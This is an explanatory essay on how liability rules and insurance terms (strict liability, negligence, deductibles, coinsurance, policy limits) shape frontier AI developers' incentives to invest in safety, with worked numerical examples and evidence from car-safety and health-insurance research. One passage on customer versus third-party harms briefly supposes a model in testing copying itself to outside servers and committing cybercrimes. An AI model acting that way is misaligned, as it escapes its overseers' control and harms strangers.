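# Liability and insurance designs that keep AI developers exposed to residual risk

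## What does it mean for an AI developer to stay exposed to residual risk?

An AI developer stays exposed to residual risk when liability law and insurance contracts are arranged so that it still pays for a good part of the harm its safeguards fail to stop. Liability law determines whether a victim can recover a loss, and from whom. Insurance contracts determine how much of that bill the company can pass on to an insurer. A company that expects to pay for harm has a financial reason to prevent it. Economists and lawyers worked out this effect from the 1960s onwards for drivers, manufacturers and firms that use explosives. Researchers now apply it to frontier AI developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable models. A developer that adds a safeguard may also gain cheaper insurance or lighter legal duties, and these can weaken its reasons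 to take care.

### Residual risk and who carries it

Developers make their AI systems safer by testing them before release, filtering out dangerous requests, monitoring how people use them, and building in ways to shut them down, but some risk remains. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines this residual risk as "risk remaining after risk treatment" in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST advises organisations not to aim for zero risk, since some failures will happen anyway and the attempt can waste scarce resources.

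The expected harm from an event is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains after all safeguards are in place. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives the example of a 10% chance of owing $100,000. The expected cost is $10,000, which is the average amount a person would pay if they faced the same gamble many times. Someone who considers the gamble and a certain loss of $10,000 equally bad is risk-neutral. Economists often assume that companies are risk-neutral because shareholders can spread their money over many firms, though a manager whose own job is at stake may be more cautious.

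The legal scholar Weil (2024) argues in *The limits of liability* that developers and their customers capture most of the benefit of more capable AI, while most of the risk falls on third parties who have no choice about it. Economists call a cost imposed on third parties an externality. A developer internalises the externality when it pays for the harm it causes, through damages to victims, insurance premiums or fees to the state.

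### Strict liability and negligence

Most accident claims fall under one of two legal rules. Under strict liability, a party that causes harm pays for it whether or not it was at fault. Under negligence, it pays only if its care fell below the legal standard of due care. Negligence is the usual rule. Strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives (Shavell, *Liability for Accidents*, 2008).

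Shavell compares the rules using the example of an accident that would cost its victims 100. The party that might cause the accident can take no care, moderate care or high care, and the last three columns show what each choice would cost that party on average.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Cost to the injurer with no liability | Under strict liability | Under negligence (due care is moderate) |
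|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 3 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 6 | 14 | 6 |

Moderate care is best for society because it gives the lowest total of care and harm, 13. High care would cost another 3 and prevent only 2 of harm. An injurer that owes nothing takes no care. A strictly liable injurer pays for both care and harm, so its cheapest choice is also the best one for society. Negligence also leads to moderate care, because the injurer spends 3 to avoid a liability of 15. But under negligence the court must be able to determine the right standard of care and whether the injurer met it, whereas under strict liability it only has to measure the harm.

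The two rules differ in their effect on activity level, which is how much of a risky activity a party does. Care is how carefully the party does it. For a driver, care includes slowing down for bends, and activity level is the number of miles driven. For an AI developer, care would include testing and monitoring, while activity level would include how many systems it trains and how widely it deploys them.

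Suppose the injurer in the table takes moderate care and can repeat its activity. Each round then costs 3 in care and causes 10 in expected harm. In Shavell's example, the first round is worth 40 to the injurer, the second 20 and the third 9. Society gains from a round only if it is worth more than 13, so two rounds are best. A strictly liable injurer stops after two because it pays for both the care and the harm. Under negligence, a careful injurer never pays for the harm. It goes on to a third round because that round is worth 9 and costs it only 3, even though the round adds 10 in expected harm to others.

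Under a negligence rule, a developer that meets the standard of care does not have to pay for the harm that remains, however large it is, although courts make mistakes and a careful developer may still lose some cases. The more dangerous an activity remains despite due care, the more harm the developer avoids paying for. Shavell adds that the same problem affects any conduct that courts find hard to include in the standard of care, such as research and development. A judge can decide whether a developer ran a customary test before release much more easily than whether it should have spent three more years inventing a better one.

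Whether the victim is a customer also matters. Customers who understand a product's dangers will pay less for a risky one, which gives the seller a reason to take care even without liability. In Shavell's example, a maker that takes no care sells at 10, but buyers expect to suffer harm of 9, so the full cost to them is 19. A careful rival charges 12 and leaves buyers with expected harm of 3, for a full cost of 15, so it wins their business. This mechanism fails if buyers cannot tell a safe maker from a careless one, as seems likely for much complicated technology. It also does not protect strangers, because they were not going to buy the product anyway.

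Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes AI accidents that harm a developer's customers from those that harm third parties. If an AI coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down the systems of the company that bought it, the victim is a customer. If a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits large cybercrimes, the victims may never have dealt with the developer. Trout, who works for an AI insurance start-up, concludes from the economic literature that liability does more to encourage care when third parties are harmed, because the market does less.

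### Insurance, insolvency and legal protection

Even a strictly liable developer may end up paying for little of the harm it causes. Three things can shrink its share.

Insurance is the most familiar of them. The developer pays a premium, and the insurer pays claims in return. Most contracts leave part of the loss with the buyer. A deductible is the first part of a loss, which the insured company pays before the insurer pays anything. Under coinsurance, the company pays a fixed percentage of every insured loss. In property insurance, the word instead refers to a clause that penalises owners who buy too little cover, according to the *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. On a $10 million claim under a policy with a $1 million deductible and 20% coinsurance on the rest, the company pays the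 first $1 million and then $1.8 million of the remaining $9 million, and the insurer pays $7.2 million. If the policy limit were $5 million, the insurer would pay only that amount and the company would owe the other $5 million.

People may take less care when someone else pays for part of the loss, which economists call moral hazard. Shavell recounts that fear of moral hazard led many countries to delay the sale of liability insurance for decades, and that the Soviet Union did not allow it at all. He still thinks such insurance is desirable in the basic case, because buyers are better off, or they would not buy it, and victims are fully compensated either way. That argument is weaker when the injurer cannot pay in full. Trout cites some estimates that liability insurers make 90% of all payments to victims of civil wrongs. How much of the loss a developer bears after an accident therefore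 depends heavily on the terms of its policy.

Insolvency limits a developer's exposure to risk, although contracts don't mention this limit. A company with too few assets to pay the damages it could owe is judgment-proof. Trout (2026) points out in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that victims or taxpayers then pay the rest.

Legal protection has the same effect by design. A liability cap sets a maximum on the damages a defendant owes for one event. A safe harbour reduces or removes liability for companies that meet set requirements, such as following a published safety standard. Developers also avoid liability for some harms because no one could bring a workable claim for them. Weil's example is the use of AI systems to spread misinformation or interfere with elections.

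Victims of an insured developer still receive compensation, while victims of an insolvent or protected developer may not. These situations differ less in how they affect the developer's incentives, because in each one the developer can cause more harm without paying more.

### An invented developer

We can compare the rules and contracts in dollars by applying them to one made-up company. It has $50 billion in assets that creditors could reach to collect a court's award. Its safeguards are already in place, and the remaining harm falls on third parties. Each year it faces a 10% chance of an ordinary incident that costs others $1 billion, and a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that costs others $500 billion. The ordinary incident adds $0.1 billion to expected harm and the catastrophe adds $0.5 billion, so the residual risk is $0.6 billion a year.

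Five-sixths of that figure comes from a catastrophe that happens on average once in a thousand years. The developer could operate for decades and build a reassuring record without experiencing it. Its assets would cover the cost of the ordinary incident fifty times over, but only a tenth of the cost of the catastrophe.

The probabilities are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates for a real company, but both scales of loss have counterparts in the industry. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its filing to sell shares to the public, disclosed a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover and warned that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can pay.

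### The marginal stake

A developer's incentives depend on how the amount it pays after an accident changes with the harm, so the total alone is a poor guide to them. The marginal stake is the part of one more dollar of harm that the developer itself pays.

Suppose the ordinary incident costs one dollar more than the expected $1 billion. An uninsured, strictly liable developer pays the extra dollar, so its marginal stake is 100%. A fully insured developer, with no deductible or coinsurance and a policy limit well above the loss, pays none of it, so its marginal stake is zero.

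The fully insured developer may still pay a lot for insurance. A premium that only matched its expected claims from the ordinary incident would be $100 million a year. But if the premium is the same whatever the developer does, it gives the developer no reason to be careful.

Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and cuts the chance of the ordinary incident from 10% to 6%. Expected harm to others falls from $100 million a year to $60 million. The uninsured developer would expect to pay $40 million less in damages, so it would buy the safeguard. The fully insured developer would spend $20 million and save nothing, unless its insurer noticed the improvement and lowered the premium. Between these extremes, the developer's saving is its marginal stake multiplied by $40 million. The safeguard therefore pays for itself only if the stake is above 50%, although the public would benefit from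 it at any stake.

Adding a safeguard can also change how much the developer stands to lose if its AI causes harm. The safeguard gives the developer room to move faster or deploy more widely, a response economists call risk compensation. If new insurance or legal protection comes with the safeguard, the developer no longer pays for the harm this extra activity causes. The added risk can then cancel out the safeguard's benefit, leaving the public no safer than before.

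## If a developer pays for all the harm it causes, does it matter that safeguards lead it to take more risk?

In principle it does not matter, because a developer that pays for all the harm it causes takes on extra risk only when the extra activity is worth more than the harm it adds. But this holds only under several conditions, and a real AI developer is unlikely to meet them all. Most of the evidence on how people respond to safeguards comes from research on cars, and economists have argued over it for fifty years.

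### Evidence from cars

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required cars to have several safety features, including seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column and a dual braking system (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Engineering studies implied that without such devices a fifth more people would die on the roads each year. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman found no such benefit in the death rate, which he explained by arguing that drivers who feel safer drive more recklessly. Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) describes his hypothesis that drivers have a "demand for risk" and contrasts his result with other studies that had found large reductions in deaths among car occupants.

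Peltzman's data suggested that the rules saved some people inside cars but led to more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, leaving total deaths unchanged. According to Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, he later accepted criticisms of how he had used the data, and seat belts did save lives, though reckless driving offset part of the gain. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he calls the study "a primitive piece of work" and says his critics accept the theory and disagree only about the size of the effect.

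Later estimates of that size vary widely. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering benefits of the devices were much larger. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, studied US states from 1983 to 1997, when almost all of them passed seat belt laws. If belts made drivers careless, more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists should have died, since belts don't protect them. Cohen and Einav found no statistically significant increase in these deaths, while deaths among car occupants fell. They explained that some earlier studies had found an increase because people are more likely to wear belts where driving is dangerous, which makes belts look harmful in a simple comparison. They avoided this problem by using the new laws to isolate changes in belt use.

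They estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, well below the government's estimate of 5,536. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, a later reassessment, replicated their finding that the laws cut occupant deaths by 4% to 6%.

Other studies found much more offsetting. Using data on individual drivers, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, which suggests that drivers used the extra safety to go faster. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Offsetting may be strongest where speed brings a large reward. If so, an AI developer competing for customers would probably respond to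 safeguards more like a racing driver than a commuter.

These studies count crashes, injuries and deaths but not what the driver gained, such as a shorter trip, so they cannot show whether the extra risk was worth taking.

### When a rise in total harm is a gain

Suppose the invented developer is choosing how many systems to deploy. All amounts are in millions of dollars, and the developer can easily pay for the harm. The benefit of *s* deployments is 10*s* − *s*²/2, and the developer keeps all of it. The developer starts with the best uses, so each deployment is worth less than the one before, and one more is worth about 10 − *s*. Each also causes expected harm of *h* to strangers, which the developer pays for in full. The developer therefore adds deployments until 10 − *s* equals *h*, which gives *s* = 10 − *h*.

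If *h* is 8, the developer makes 2 deployments. The benefit is 18, the harm is 16, and the net benefit is 2. If a safeguard cuts *h* to 5, the developer makes 5 deployments, with a benefit of 37.5 and harm of 25. Total harm rises by more than half, but the net benefit rises from 2 to 12.5.

Part of that gain would have come without any expansion. If the developer had stayed at 2 deployments, harm would have fallen to 10 and the net benefit would have been 8. The 3 extra deployments add 19.5 in benefit and 15 in harm, for the other 4.5 in net benefit. Under full liability, the offsetting behaviour therefore increases the net benefit.

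Total harm is the wrong test here because deploying nothing would minimise it. In this example, it also rises and then falls as safeguards improve, peaking when *h* is 5. A better safeguard that cut *h* to 2 would lead to 8 deployments with a net benefit of 32, while total harm would be 16, the same as at the start.

Some readers will still reject net benefit as the test. They may argue that victims have rights, and that paying a stranger injured by an AI system is not the same as getting their consent to the risk. They may add that payment can't undo some harms, such as death. Readers may also object that the developer keeps the whole 12.5 while the victims are, at best, no worse off than before.

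Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) contains the classic version of the argument. It sets aside whether the distribution is fair and adds up everyone's benefits, minus accident losses and the cost of preventing them. The objection about who gains is weakest when victims actually receive full compensation, and a government could also tax the developer's profit. The objections about rights and irreversible harm are harder to answer, because higher damages do not address them.

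### Negligence leaves the activity level unpriced

The developer in the example is strictly liable. Under negligence, it would have no reason to stop at 5 deployments, because a careful developer does not pay for the harm that remains.

For a business, the effect works through prices. Shavell considers taxi drivers in a competitive market. Under a negligence rule, careful drivers don't pay for the accidents they cause, so fares are too low, people take too many rides and taxis hit too many pedestrians. Strict liability raises the fare by the expected harm per ride, and demand falls. Similarly, a strictly liable AI developer would have to charge more for its riskier services, and customers would use them less.

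Strict liability has a weakness when victims can also affect the risk. If it compensates every careful pedestrian in full, pedestrians have no reason to walk less. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and harm can give both sides the right activity level, because each side would have to bear the whole loss to choose correctly. He concludes that strict liability is better when limiting the injurer's activity matters more than limiting the victim's. That seems to be the case for most harm from AI to strangers, who can do little to avoid it.

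However, courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that requiring the activity to be uncommon is a mistake. This requirement could matter a good deal for AI, because few companies train frontier models but many people use them. Whether strict liability applies may therefore depend on whether a court treats training or use as the activity.

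### What happens when the conditions fail

The argument assumes that the developer judges the risk correctly, can pay, and is not racing a rival. It also assumes that courts make the developer pay for all the harm and that money can make up for it. The table shows how the example changes when courts make the developer pay for only half the harm, when it is racing a rival, and when it is wrong about its safeguard. The last column gives the net benefit of the extra deployments alone.

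| Situation | Deployments, before → after | Total harm | Net benefit | From the extra deployments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for all harm | 2 → 5 | 16 → 25 | 2 → 12.5 | +4.5 |
| Courts charge for half the harm | 6 → 7.5 | 48 → 37.5 | −6 → 9.4 | −2.6 |
| Each deployment also takes 3 from a rival | 5 → 8 | 40 → 40 | −2.5 → 8 | −4.5 |
| Safeguard fails, but the developer trusts it | 2 → 5 | 16 → 40 | 2 → −2.5 | −4.5 |

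When courts make the developer pay for only half of any additional harm (a marginal stake of 50%), it deploys too much even before the safeguard is added. The safeguard still helps, but the extra deployments it leads to do more harm than good. With these numbers, those deployments produce a net gain only if the developer pays for more than about 77% of the harm.

Courts are likely to miss much of the harm a developer causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Weil, who wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance, gives the example of a leading developer that publishes details of its model and training. Rivals catch up, and the leaders respond by moving faster and taking less care. He thinks holding the first developer liable for the resulting harm would be neither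 feasible nor appropriate. He also warns that strict rules in one country may push AI development abroad, where victims could struggle to collect damages.

Safety also depends on which companies face the rules. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds general-purpose AI and others that adapt it for particular uses. In the model, weak safety standards that apply only to the companies adapting the AI can make it less safe, while suitable standards for both kinds of company can improve safety and performance. The model concerns regulation rather than damages, but it is a reason to be wary of liability rules that leave out the original developer.

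Money cannot fully make up for many injuries. Shavell finds that diners who will be fully compensated for food poisoning don't need to know how likely it is, but he limits this result to poisoning that could not kill them. Damages for a death can still make a developer careful if courts set them high enough, even though they don't fully compensate the victim. But the developer has to be able to pay them, and the hypothetical developer could not pay for the catastrophe it might cause.

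### Races between developers

A developer may gain from deploying simply because it gets ahead of a rival. In the table's third case, each deployment takes 3 in business from a rival, which is income for the developer but no gain for society because the rival loses the same amount. The developer therefore deploys too much even though it pays for all the harm. Weil accepts that winner-take-all races may create problems that charging for harm does not fully address.

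*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states to deploy a powerful technology. In each period a state can wait and learn more, or deploy. Deploying a more capable version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, winning leaves it unchanged, and losing the race reduces it by an amount between 0 and 1, called enmity.

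In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead of the other. Both states always deploy the most capable version available to them if its chance of causing disaster is below about 17%. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can wait. Above about 20%, the leader can wait too, and if its rival catches up, both deploy a weaker and safer version. Research that cut the risk from just above 20% to just below 17% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would stop holding back. Once both are deploying their most capable versions, further safety improvements lower the overall risk.

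Stafford and colleagues distinguish this risk compensation from moral hazard. Full liability removes moral hazard but not risk compensation. In one extension of their model, a disaster harms mainly the state that caused it, which is close to full liability. Safety improvements can still backfire in that case, because each state wants to avoid losing. This is the most direct evidence against relying on liability alone, although it comes from a model of states rather than companies.

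People behave similarly in a laboratory version of the problem. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who made an unsafe choice bore its risk themselves. Falling behind led participants to choose unsafe development.

Recent work on companies gives liability a larger role. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. Each lab has reason to go too fast, both because it bears only part of the danger it adds and because it wants to win the prize. In an illustrative scenario, the racing labs complete a critical period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would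 take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe.

Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk. Gan's averages imply that first making each lab bear all the danger it adds would close 60% to 70% of the gap, or about 80% in a milder scenario where racing at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe. The two effects overlap because a lab that bears more of the danger also finds the prize less tempting. Charging for harm would therefore slow this race a great deal without ending it. The model counts only the labs' own losses, so liability for harm to the public would slow them further if they could pay.

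Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit the speed of development. As in the taxi problem, the rules cover care but not activity. Gan expects no slowdown from the accord because each lab would still gain as much from speeding up.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without any government rule. They find that the firms race when the risk of disaster is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate risk, they may do either, depending on what each firm expects of the other. In the model, a disaster costs the firms only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also bore some of society's losses. Liability could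 therefore lead some firms to hold back when they would otherwise race.

Whether the extra risk matters may depend on how quickly rivals can see each other slow down. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms that can immediately see each other stop do not go beyond a fixed limit when the risk is high enough. If they find out too slowly, it can be rational for both to keep going until a disaster happens.

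### Overconfidence and the winner's curse

A developer responds to the harm it expects, which may differ from the harm it causes. In the last row of the table, the safeguard does nothing but the developer believes it works. The developer expands from 2 deployments to 5, and society is worse off than it would have been without the safeguard. More generally, a fully liable developer that underestimates harm by half behaves like a well-informed developer that pays for only half the harm it causes.

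Trout expects overconfidence to be common in frontier AI, a young industry with many venture-backed start-ups. He also points to the winner's curse. In an auction, the bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win and pay too much. Something similar can happen when several developers judge the same risk. Suppose the true harm per deployment is 11, so no deployment is worthwhile, and three developers estimate it at 8, 11 and 14, which is correct on average. The developer that estimated 8 still makes 2 deployments, which bring a benefit of 18 and cause harm of 22, while the other two deploy nothing.

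One reply is that liability makes the optimist pay for its mistake. It loses 4, so it should learn or run out of money. This is a good answer for the invented developer's ordinary incidents, but not for its catastrophe, which is so rare that experience would probably never correct a badly wrong estimate.

Courts could also charge a developer more than the actual harm to make up for its optimism bias, but they would have to know how large the bias was. Trout proposes bringing in an insurer, which would lose money if it shared that optimism. But competition can undermine this too, because insurers sometimes underprice a risk to win market share, and the insurer that most underestimates a developer's risk will offer it the cheapest policy.

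## How do deductibles and coinsurance keep an insured developer careful?

Deductibles and coinsurance keep an insured developer careful by leaving it to pay part of each loss. They matter most when the insurer cannot see how careful the developer is and so cannot reward better safeguards with a lower premium. A deductible gives the developer a reason to prevent incidents, and coinsurance also gives it a reason to limit the damage when one happens. Both depend on the developer keeping its share of the loss, and it has several ways to pass that share on.

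### Why partial cover can be better than full cover

The theory began with health insurance. In 1963, the economist Kenneth Arrow argued in *Uncertainty and Medical Care* that people who dislike risk should want full insurance if the premium equals the claims the insurer expects to pay. If the insurer adds a fixed percentage to cover its own costs, buyers do best with a deductible, paying small losses themselves and fully insuring the rest. Arrow also saw that insured patients use more medical care and that insurers had introduced coinsurance partly in response, but he did not think this weakened the case for offering many more kinds of insurance.

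Mark Pauly replied to Arrow in 1968 that full cover can be a bad deal even for people who dislike risk. *The economics of moral hazard* (2010) reprints part of his comment. A fully insured patient uses medical care as if it were free, but the premium has to cover the extra use. Pauly saw the extra use as the result "not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior". Arrow accepted the point in a reply, according to Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard*.

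Shavell (1979), in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance*, distinguished insurers that can see how careful the buyer is from those that can't. He later applied the idea to liability in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000). In his example, a person with $150,000 has a 10% chance of owing $100,000. A $1,000 precaution would cut the chance to 7%, reducing the expected liability by $3,000.

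If the insurer can see whether the person takes the precaution, it charges $7,000 for full cover with the precaution and $10,000 without it. The person spends $1,000 on the precaution to save $3,000 on the premium, and has $142,000 left whatever happens. No contract could do better, because the person takes the worthwhile precaution and bears no risk.

If the insurer can't see the precaution, a fully insured person has no reason to take it. The insurer expects this and charges $10,000 for full cover. If the person buys only $60,000 of cover, an accident would cost them $40,000. The precaution then saves them an average of 3% of $40,000, or $1,200, which is more than it costs. The insurer can work this out, so it bases the premium on a 7% risk and charges $4,200.

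The last column of the table shows the guaranteed amount of money the person would value as much as each contract, under Shavell's assumption about how strongly they dislike risk.

| Contract | Premium | Takes the precaution? | Equivalent certain wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $0 | Yes | $140,200 |
| Full cover, care hidden | $10,000 | No | $140,000 |
| $60,000 of cover, care hidden | $4,200 | Yes | $141,800 |
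| Full cover, care visible | $7,000 | Yes | $142,000 |

Partial cover comes within about $200 of the ideal here, but it doesn't always work this well. Shavell points out that a person may be unwilling to bear the share of the loss that would make a precaution worthwhile. They will then buy more cover and skip the precaution. *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (Parra and Winter, 2023) gives the general result that when a buyer dislikes risk and the insurer can't see how much care they take, the best contract always includes some insurance but never full insurance.

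Holmstrom (1979) proved in *Moral hazard and observability* that a deductible alone is the best way to make the buyer share losses if the buyer's care affects only the chance of an accident and the insurer is risk-neutral. In that case, the size of a loss is no evidence of how careful the buyer was, so making the buyer pay more for a larger loss would expose them to more risk without giving them more reason to take care.

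### What changes for a large company

Partial cover is a compromise between protecting the buyer from risk and keeping the buyer careful. A large company needs less of this protection because it is closer to risk-neutral. To a risk-neutral buyer, three of the contracts in the table are each worth $142,000. Only full cover with hidden care is worth less, because it leads the buyer to skip a worthwhile precaution.

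Moral hazard is easier to solve for a risk-neutral company, which can keep the whole risk and with it the full incentive to be careful. Harris and Raviv (1979) show that nobody gains by monitoring a risk-neutral party, since a suitable division of the risk already solves the problem. In practice, insurers also charge more than the fair premium, which gives a risk-neutral company a reason to buy no insurance.

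Large companies buy insurance, which economists have long found puzzling. Parra and Winter suggest these companies are paying for the insurer's expertise in assessing and reducing risk. Trout adds that proof of insurance can reassure business customers who struggle to judge a new technology. An insurer can serve both purposes without paying most of an ordinary loss.

A large developer could therefore accept a much bigger deductible than a person or a small firm. A deductible of $0.6 billion is 1.2% of the invented developer's assets, but it could bankrupt a start-up. Managers may still want more cover than shareholders need.

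### Preventing incidents and limiting the damage

The hypothetical developer's $20 million safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion incident from 10% to 6%, so each year the developer saves, on average, 4% of what it would have to pay after an incident. In these examples, the premium does not change if the developer adds a safeguard after buying the policy.

An uninsured developer buys the safeguard, but a fully insured one doesn't. A deductible leads an insured developer to buy it only if the deductible is above $0.5 billion. With a deductible of $0.25 billion, the safeguard saves the developer only $10 million, which is too little to justify buying it. With a deductible of $0.6 billion, it saves $24 million, and the developer buys it.

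The developer may prefer the larger deductible. Under the $0.6 billion deductible, the insurer would pay $0.4 billion after an incident. If the insurer expects the developer to buy the safeguard, a fair premium is $24 million a year. The developer also spends $20 million on the safeguard and expects to pay $36 million towards incidents, which brings its total to $80 million. Full cover would cost the developer $100 million a year, because the insurer would expect it to skip the safeguard.

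Coinsurance of 60% has the same effect on this safeguard, because the developer again pays $0.6 billion of a $1 billion loss. Deductibles and coinsurance have different effects when a safeguard reduces the size of a loss. Parra and Winter compare burglar alarms, which make a theft less likely, with fire sprinklers, which reduce fire damage but don't prevent fires. An AI developer could prevent an incident by testing a model before release, or contain one with a system that detects misuse early and shuts off access.

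Suppose a containment measure costs $10 million a year and cuts the loss from an incident from $1 billion to $0.7 billion. If the chance of an incident is 10% a year, the measure prevents $30 million a year in expected harm. Under the $0.6 billion deductible, the developer pays $0.6 billion after an incident with or without the measure, so the measure saves it nothing. Under 60% coinsurance, the measure cuts the developer's share from $0.6 billion to $0.42 billion. That saves the developer an average of $18 million a year, which is more than the measure costs, so it buys the measure.

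A developer's financial incentive to prevent an incident depends on how much it would pay if one happened, while its incentive to contain the incident depends on how much it would pay of each additional dollar of loss. If losses above the deductible are fully insured, the developer pays nothing toward further losses within that insured layer. Under coinsurance, it pays the same share of each additional dollar up to the policy limit.

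The developer can buy both measures, but containment makes each incident cheaper, so preventing one saves less. The table shows the developer's average yearly cost in millions of dollars, including the measures and its share of the losses but not the premium.

| What the developer pays after an incident | Neither measure | Safeguard only | Containment only | Both | Its cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
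| The whole loss | 100 | 80 | 80 | 72 | Both |
| Nothing | 0 | 20 | 10 | 30 | Neither |
| The first $0.25 billion | 25 | 35 | 35 | 45 | Neither |
| The first $0.6 billion | 60 | 56 | 70 | 66 | Safeguard |
| 60% of the loss | 60 | 56 | 52 | 55.2 | Containment |
| 75% of the loss | 75 | 65 | 62.5 | 61.5 | Both |

The public would be best off with both measures, because together they give the lowest total cost of care and harm. If coinsurance leaves the developer with 60% of losses, each measure is worth buying on its own, but the developer buys only containment. It buys both only if its share is above about 71%. An insurer that tested the two measures separately would therefore set the share too low.

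A deductible works well for encouraging care that prevents incidents, but coinsurance is better where the developer can also limit the damage. Holmstrom's argument for the deductible is weaker for a large company. Suppose an incident were equally likely to cost $0.7 billion or $1.3 billion. The developer would pay $0.6 billion either way under a $0.6 billion deductible, but $0.42 billion or $0.78 billion under 60% coinsurance. The average payment is the same, and a company with $50 billion in assets could easily absorb the variation. High coinsurance therefore seems the better choice for a large developer, although deductibles save the cost of processing small claims.

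Deductibles can also encourage a company to gamble. Zeckhauser (1995), in *Insurance and Catastrophes*, gives the example of a company that owns a contaminated waste site. Cleaning it up costs 100, while leaving it alone carries a 20% chance of a loss of 1,000, for an expected cost of 200. Suppose the company's insurance policy has a deductible of 200 and requires it to pay 10% of any loss above that. If the waste leaks, the company pays only 280, so its expected cost from leaving the site alone is 56 and it does not clean up. If it instead had to pay 60% of any loss, with no deductible, its expected cost would be 120 and it would clean up the site.

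An AI developer that finds weak evidence of a dangerous flaw in a released model faces a similar choice. Withdrawing the model leads to a sure but limited loss of revenue, which insurance probably won't cover. Leaving it in use may cost the developer nothing, or may lead to a large loss, most of which the insurer would pay.

Zeckhauser calls this problem distribution distortion, because the insured company chooses a worse distribution of possible losses. In one of his numerical examples, the buyer chose larger losses on average under the best available deductible, and coinsurance, which splits every loss in a fixed proportion, worked better. With other numbers, a deductible can work better. He also suggests capping what the insurer pays, so that the company pays the part of a large loss above the cap instead of the first part.

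An ordinary policy limit already leaves the developer exposed to large losses, because the developer pays every dollar above the limit until its assets run out. But Huberman, Mayers and Smith (1983), in *Optimal Insurance Policy Indemnity Schedules*, explain policy limits as a result of bankruptcy law, which protects companies from losses larger than their assets. Companies may therefore choose limits because they don't expect to pay the losses above them.

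### Evidence that cost-sharing changes behaviour

People who expect losses have more reason to buy generous insurance, a pattern called adverse selection. Well-insured drivers may therefore have more accidents even if insurance makes nobody less careful. To measure moral hazard, researchers need cases in which someone other than the buyer sets the buyer's level of cover.

In the 1970s and early 1980s, the RAND Health Insurance Experiment randomly assigned US families to plans under which they paid from 0% to 95% of their medical bills, up to a yearly maximum. The Cato Institute reports that the experiment found a price elasticity of demand of about 0.2, so a 10% increase in the price patients paid reduced their use of medical care by about 2%.

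An article summarised by PNHP, a US doctors' group, argues that many people in the cost-sharing plans voluntarily left the experiment. Their departure could account for almost all of the apparent fall in hospital use. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about how careful insured people are, because it mainly measured how much treatment they used, not how hard they tried to stay healthy.

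Car accidents are a closer comparison. In Israel, many employers provide car insurance as a benefit, so the driver does not choose the cover. Weisburd used this arrangement to study data from an Israeli insurer for 2001 to 2008. In a draft of the study, she estimated that cutting the driver's cost of an accident by $100 raises the chance of an accident by 3.4 to 3.7 percentage points. Some of this large effect could come from drivers reporting minor accidents that they would otherwise have paid for themselves.

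Both studies suggest that people respond when they bear more of the cost, but the studies are a poor guide to how strongly an AI developer would respond. Patients and drivers spend their own money, while a developer's engineers and managers mostly spend the shareholders' money.

Danzon (1985), in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*, observes that doctors typically have almost complete liability cover, although theory predicts that their policies should leave them with part of each loss. She argues that an insurer has less reason to defend a doctor in court when the doctor pays part of the damages. Suppose an insurer pays all the legal costs but only 40% of the damages. Spending another $1 million on lawyers might cut the damages by $2 million, but the insurer would save only $0.8 million and so would not spend it.

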